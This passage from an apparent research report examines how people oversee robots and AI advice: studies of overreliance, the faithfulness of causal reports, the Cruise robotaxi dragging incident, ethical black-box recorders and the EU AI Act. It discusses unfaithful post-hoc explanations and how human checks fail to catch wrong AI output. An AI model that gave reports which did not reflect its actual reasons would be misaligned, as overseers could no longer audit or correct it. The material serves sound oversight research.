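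| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. A trained operator would start out better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

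With sources alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the improvement on wrong answers, but people accepted even more of the right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, leaving out the explanation is better only when more than about 43% of the answers are wrong. The threshold is lower for a robot whose wrong repairs cause damage.

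Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. This supports the idea that a causal report can help people spot its errors, but most people still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted. With only three contradictory explanations, differences between the questions may also explain part of the gap.

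### Making the advice cheap to verify

When the AI's answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes per question with sources and 0.89 without. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't, though the people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

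In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how hard it was to check an AI's answers. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong 20% of the time. In the first study, with 340 people, half saw only the AI's chosen exit and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, where people could more easily find the way themselves.

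The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI wrote its path as a list of turns ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In another study, with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct maze answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Both results fit the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile.

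The most dramatic result came from a version in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the fifteen people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result is the least useful for robots, because software that can detect the crossing can also reject the answer and could look for another one. Even in the ordinary version, every wrong path went through a wall, so a careful person could always find the error, whereas a robot's wrong diagnosis may fit everything in its report.

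People may also choose a quick check that can't reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. Similarly, an operator who quickly checks a wet bottle by weighing it learns nothing about the water. The robot's report should therefore name a test that distinguishes the stated cause from other possible causes.

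### Asking for a judgement first

People who have already formed a view may notice wrong advice more easily. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept a suggestion quickly. One made people decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

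| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs, pooled in the table, recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

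Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing greatly improved accuracy on wrong suggestions, these averages imply that accuracy on right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them.

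Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In another study it describes, partial solutions, which leave some of the work to the user, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. Leaving gaps in a causal report to make the operator think is therefore probably a bad idea.

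*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with plans, which are closer to a robot's planned recovery. The researchers asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental load. Asking both may not have helped, and may even have done harm. People thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between such designs.

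Asking the operator of a stopped robot "what went wrong?" before showing the robot's diagnosis takes a few seconds. This may help trained operators more than it helped Buçinca and colleagues' participants, who got only about half of the critical meals right without AI. Almost everyone in the unaided AutoCAMS group diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so an operator's first answer would usually have contradicted the aid's wrong diagnosis.

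### Showing how likely the advice is to be right

Showing a likelihood could help people decide when to check, but there are several different likelihoods a report could show. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three. Sixty students kept a drifting circle on target while watching for people in pictures from simulated drones. An automatic detector warned them of threats. They could view only one task at a time, and each trial lasted ten seconds.

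The figures below are for the less reliable of two detectors. It was wrong in 11 of its 24 alerts, compared with 4 of 18 for the other detector.

| Type of figure | What it describes | Values shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | How often the detector is right | 74% |
| Predictive values | How often an alert means a threat, and silence means none | 54% and 92% |
| Detection rates | How often a threat triggers an alert, and its absence leaves the detector silent | 87% and 69% |

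The type of figure didn't significantly change how often people followed an alert without looking at the pictures, or how accurately they detected threats. But when the less reliable detector was silent, people who saw predictive values left the pictures unchecked 84% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw detection rates. This gave the predictive-value group more time for the drifting circle. Across both detectors, people had higher total scores with predictive values or overall success than with detection rates.

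This experiment gives little reason to expect that a better confidence figure would help operators reject wrong diagnoses, because a robot's diagnosis is more like an alert than the absence of one. Every group saw a confidence figure, so the experiment also can't show whether any of the figures is better than no figure.

It does suggest how to present the robot's track record. A table of how often the robot mistakes each cause for another gives detection rates, which people find hard to use. The software should combine those rates with the current share of wet bottles and show the operator how often a "weak grip" diagnosis is right under those conditions.

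Other studies also suggest that likelihood figures are a weak safeguard. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people who saw the AI's confidence did no better than people working alone. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, found that different ways of showing uncertainty did not have uniform effects on trust and reliance. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) had a more encouraging result. People worked with a robot that moved through a grid, and teams failed less often when the robot gave informed reports on its own ability than when it gave none. Those reports covered how well the robot could do the task, not what caused a failure.

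Likelihoods may be more useful for deciding which diagnoses an operator sees. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond dividing the cases this way. Splitting Bansal and colleagues' reviews at the median confidence would have sent people 25 answers with 7 errors and let through 25 with 1 error. An operator who sees errors that often has good reason to check. But the split depends on a confidence score that separates right diagnoses from wrong ones, and nobody would check the confident errors before the robot acts.

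### Oversight as a lasting job

A design that works in a fifteen-minute session may become a nuisance by the third week of use. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence on oversight as part of a real job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

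The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the reviews repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- messages to students
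- one revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback

The tutors liked the filter, which let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, and the eighth's rating didn't change. But all except one rated the task as no more sociable, or less so, and they were still unsure of their impact. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. They also found that tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had defined what the assistant should do.

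The study had no comparison group, gave tutors only about three weeks with the new interface, and didn't measure whether they caught more errors. The tutors also reviewed finished conversations, so they were under less time pressure than someone approving a recovery. But a robot operator could easily face the same problem. If she rejects "the grip was too weak" and never learns what the mechanic found, she can't tell whether her judgement is improving. She also misses the chance to find out that she accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in the AutoCAMS experiments, finding this out made people more careful.

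Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the job as well as the screen design, through shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI help. For example, an operator might diagnose every twentieth dropped bottle without a report. The study by Faas and colleagues did not test these proposals.

### The dropped-bottle report, revised

The table applies these results to the earlier report. No experiment has tested this report on a robot, so "Tested" means that researchers tried a similar change on another task.

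| Field | Revised entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The bottle slid out one second into the lift. The video opens at that moment. | Inferred |
| Operator's diagnosis (new) | Weak grip, slippery surface, heavy bottle or not sure. The fields below appear after she answers. | Tested on meals, but only pooled with two other designs |
| Quick test (new) | Run a finger along the bottle. If it slides freely, more force will not help. | Easy checks tested on mazes, this one inferred |
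| Stated cause | The grip was too weak. | Unchanged |
| Evidence | Slip expected at about 6 newtons for a dry half-kilogram bottle, and at about 25 if it is wet or weighs 2 kilograms. Measured: about 6. Link to the force log. | Links tested on quiz questions, expected values inferred |
| Alternatives | Slippery surface: the camera shows a bright patch, which may be water. Heavy bottle: the wrist sensor showed a normal load. | A second argument tested on reviews and law questions, with no gain in accuracy |
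| Confidence | In 20 staged drops that the robot blamed on a weak grip, it was right 17 times. | Type of figure tested on threat alerts, with no effect on following them |
| Planned recovery | Grip at 12 newtons, lift one centimetre, check the force, then repeat the lift. Assumes a dry half-kilogram bottle. | A question about assumptions tested on writing plans, a stated assumption inferred |
| Earlier reports (new) | What inspections found after the last ten "weak grip" diagnoses. | Inferred from the tutors' complaints |

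The evidence field is meant to expose a diagnosis that conflicts with the measurements. If a wet bottle slipped at 12 newtons and the robot still blamed a weak grip, the report would show an expected grip force of 6 newtons and a measured force of 12. The software could also flag the mismatch, because the expected value comes from the grip formula and not from the model that wrote the diagnosis. A faulty force sensor could hide the mismatch, so the operator still needs the finger test.

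The planned recovery specifies a force because "grip harder" could mean 12 newtons or 30. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. The report states the plan's assumption instead of asking about it because the operator has already answered one question, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that asking a second could do harm.

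If the new fields add half a minute per report, an operator who handles 200 drops spends another 100 minutes on them. Sending her only the less certain half of the diagnoses would cut that to 50 minutes. If the robot holds its arm still while it waits, the main drawback is this delay, which developers can weigh against the wrong repairs that the review prevents.

When the robot is already moving, the operator can't give her own diagnosis, touch the bottle and read the evidence within a two-second veto window, and a forced delay would use up the time she has to intervene. The robot should stop in a safe position before it shows the report. If stopping is dangerous, the screen should show one instruction first and the other fields later.

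## Can a causal report support an audit after the event?

Some recoveries finish before anyone can read a report about them, so a person can only audit them afterward. An auditor has more time than an operator and knows how the recovery turned out. They can spend a week investigating one dropped bottle, asking a mechanic to measure the gripper and replaying the failure in simulation.

Knowing the outcome can mislead the auditor. Suppose the bottle was wet, but the robot blamed a weak grip and cracked the plastic by squeezing harder. The bright patch in the camera image now looks like an obvious sign of water, though at the time it could just as well have been glare. To avoid this hindsight bias, the auditor has to ask what the readings supported when the robot acted. One wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the robot's method is poor, since even a robot that is right 85% of the time will be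 wrong in 15 cases out of 100.

Choosing which cases to audit by their outcome can hide wrong diagnoses. Suppose 10 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, but the robot still recovers in 6 of those 10 cases. An auditor who reviews only the failed recoveries can find at most 4 of the 10 errors, so auditors should also check a random sample of the successes.

### The records an auditor needs

| Record | Use in the audit |
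|---|---|
| Raw sensor data with times | Testing the diagnosis against readings that the diagnosing software did not select |
| The diagnosis as it stood when the robot acted | Explaining the action, which a later correction cannot do |
| The alternatives and their scores | Finding out whether the software ever considered a wet surface |
| Versions of the software, model and map | Rerunning the same decision |
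| The recovery ordered | Checking that it follows from the diagnosis |
| The recovery performed | Finding out whether the robot carried out the order |

What the software ordered can differ from what the robot did. If the software ordered a squeeze of 12 newtons and the gripper delivered 5, the recovery may have failed even though the diagnosis was right. If an operator approved the recovery, the auditor also needs to know what her screen showed and when she approved it.

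A causal report can supply the diagnosis, the alternatives and the planned recovery, but the robot has to store the other records separately.

### Did the stated cause drive the recovery?

A causal report is faithful if it states the diagnosis that led the robot to choose its recovery action, but that diagnosis can still be wrong. If the software classified the grip as weak and therefore ordered a firmer squeeze, "the grip was too weak" is a faithful account of the decision, even if the real problem was that the bottle was wet.

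A robot might squeeze harder after every drop, whatever the cause, and a language model might then generate a report from the video saying "the grip was too weak". This may be true, but it had no influence on the recovery. For an engineer who wants to fix a robot, a report that gives the wrong cause but accurately records the diagnosis the robot acted on is more useful, because it leads to the faulty classifier. The language model's report could send the engineer looking for a diagnosis step that the robot doesn't have.

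Giving the planner the diagnosis as an input makes the report more likely to reflect why the robot chose its recovery. This isn't guaranteed, because a planner that also receives the camera images may not use the diagnosis. When one language model writes both the diagnosis and the recovery, as in EMERGE-Policy, putting the diagnosis first doesn't show that it determined the recovery.

Engineers can test whether the stated diagnosis affects the robot's recovery plan by changing it in a recorded failure. For example, they replace "weak grip" with "wet surface", leave everything else the same and rerun the planner without moving the arm. If the planner uses the diagnosis, the plan should change from a firmer squeeze to a wipe or a hold at the neck. They also need to rerun the planner with the original diagnosis, because a language model may give different plans for the same input. If the plan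 changes in 70 of 100 cases with the new diagnosis and in 8 of 100 with the original, changing the diagnosis raises the rate of plan changes by about 62 percentage points.

An unchanged plan is harder to interpret. The two causes may need the same repair, or the planner may have rejected the planted cause because the images clearly contradicted it. The engineers should therefore use causes that need different repairs and failures in which the other evidence is ambiguous. Editing a text written after the recovery tests nothing, because the robot has already acted, so the engineers have to change the inputs to the decision instead.

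### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. A public filing by Cruise (2024) contains the law firm's report and, as an annex, a redacted version of Exponent's.

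Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one timeline.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the taxi. |
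| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

The software located an impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. According to Exponent, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it responded to a side impact by pulling over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong.

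Exponent's findings make it possible to work through the faithfulness test on paper.

| Change to what the software inferred | Likely effect on the recovery |
|---|---|
| It recognises the object as a pedestrian | None, because it treated everything except vehicles in the same way after a collision |
| It places the impact at the front | An emergency stop |
| It has the correct lane edge | Perhaps no pull-over, because the taxi was already in an acceptable place |

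A report that the taxi drove on because it failed to recognise a person would have sounded convincing but been unfaithful. A report limited to one cause would have left out the map's role.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) adds that, with updated software, the taxi would have stayed still. This comparison is close to a test that changes the diagnosis and checks whether the recovery changes. But the updated subsystem both classifies collisions and chooses the response, so Cruise may have changed either step.

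According to the timeline in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the taxi also misdiagnosed a mismatch between its wheels. One wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, but the taxi attributed the mismatch to a failed speed sensor. This mistake happened to help, because it made the taxi stop during a pull-over that could have continued for up to 100 feet.

### What remote staff saw, and which records revealed the dragging

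The taxi paused for only 0.05 seconds before moving again, so no one could have vetoed the pull-over. Koopman argues that it should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. The staff, who were in Arizona, connected after the pull-over had begun. In Cruise's interview notes, one recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing bumps, and another recalled seeing the taxi already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account, because one declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

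The records differ on who made the diagnosis. Quinn Emanuel, describing an explanation that Cruise staff prepared for a regulator, attributes the label "minor collision" to remote assistance. Exponent traces the decision to the taxi's software, and only that account fits a pause of 0.05 seconds. A causal report that gave the source and time of each diagnosis would have prevented this confusion.

Evidence of the dragging reached Cruise in pieces:

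- A 14-second video, available within minutes, showed the collision but ended before the pull-over.
- A contractor took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, including pictures of a trail of blood. They were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am.
- A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am. Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28 am.
- At 3:45 am, an engineering director worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath, and told his colleagues.

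Later that day, a Cruise employee phoned the state utilities regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The analyst who took the call stated in a declaration that the employee described the taxi as stopping immediately and did not mention the pull-over (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023). In other meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, because they expected viewers to see it for themselves. Connection problems interrupted several showings. One Cruise vice president watched the video with the mayor's transport adviser and did not notice that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. City officials who saw it without interruptions did notice, and asked about it.

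This supports adding a structured record to raw evidence. An entry such as "Distance moved after impact: 20 feet" is hard to miss and would have led readers to ask why the taxi moved. But a causal report written by the taxi that night would also have given "side impact" as the cause, and a hurried reader might have accepted it. The error became clear only when engineers compared that diagnosis with the videos and sensor data.

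Even good records leave room for disagreement about causes. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, using Exponent's data, concluded that it could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. The stopping distance is

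d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity takes 19.5 feet, so the taxi stops in time. At 0.5 times gravity, it takes 28 feet and the taxi hits her. An auditor therefore needs to see the assumptions behind a claim about what would have happened, as well as the recorded data.

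### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, they want the law to require a standard device that continuously keeps timestamped records of a robot's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data.

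*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each record includes the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks disagree. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones, so someone has to save the data soon after an accident.

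The draft standard has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, which could hold a diagnosis. But this field is optional, as are the robot's version number and all the sensor readings, so a recorder could meet the standard and still omit most of what an auditor needs. The standard also includes no test of whether the recorded reason is faithful.

The RoboTIPS research project tried the recorder in mock accident investigations, with volunteers playing the people involved. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that investigators correctly worked out a care robot's part in a staged accident in 2022 and found the cause of a toy robot dog's misbehaviour in 2023.

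*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial in more detail. In the scripted accident, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffles with a colleague, who falls. The worker then carries on alone until a box drops on his face. Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and read the recorder's data.

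They concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power when the box fell, because all the readings dropped to zero. This was correct, since the organisers had planned the power cut. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros, so the researchers recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal that confirms the robot is switched on and working.

The investigators had less success with the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague. However, they had little confidence in this conclusion because a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. They also found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay them. They later thought they should have read the data before the interviews to ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive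 but incomplete.

The recorder took 12 readings once per second, which may be often enough to capture a power cut. At that rate, it would have had only about a 5% chance of taking a reading during the Cruise taxi's 0.05-second stop.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and three of its articles bear on audits and oversight:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
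- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

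None of these articles specifically requires a causal report or a test of faithfulness. A log of sensor readings and commands might satisfy Article 12 without recording why the robot chose its recovery. The AutoCAMS experiments also suggest that awareness of automation bias may do little by itself to reduce it.

Only some robots count as high-risk under the Act. The duties can apply if a robot's AI is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. They can also apply if the AI is used for a purpose on the Act's list, such as certain uses in employment or education. Motor vehicles come under separate rules, so Articles 12 to 14 would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

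None of the three articles applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this law was in force by late July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case, so the 2028 date may not apply to a warehouse arm.

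### Measuring whether auditors do better

Neither the RoboTIPS investigations nor the AutoCAMS experiments measured whether a causal report makes auditors more accurate. The RoboTIPS investigations did not compare people with and without the recorder, and the AutoCAMS experiments tested operators during a fault, not auditors afterwards.

Researchers could test whether a causal report supports an audit by staging failures with known causes on a robot whose decision process they control. They would then know both what caused each failure and why the robot chose its recovery. Auditors should answer these two questions separately, because a report written after the event could help them identify the cause of the failure but mislead them about why the robot chose its recovery.

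All the auditors would get the same raw data and the same amount of time.

| Added to the raw data | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well auditors do without a report |
| A faithful report with a correct diagnosis | How much a good report helps |
| A faithful report with a wrong diagnosis | Whether auditors notice the error or repeat it |
| A plausible text written afterwards | Whether auditors mistake it for the robot's actual reason |

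Half of each group should read the raw data before the report, which would test the exoskeleton investigators' concern about the order of evidence. The researchers should also hide the outcome from half of the auditors and ask everyone whether the diagnosis was reasonable at the time the robot made it. If auditors who know that the bottle cracked judge the same diagnosis more harshly, hindsight is influencing them.
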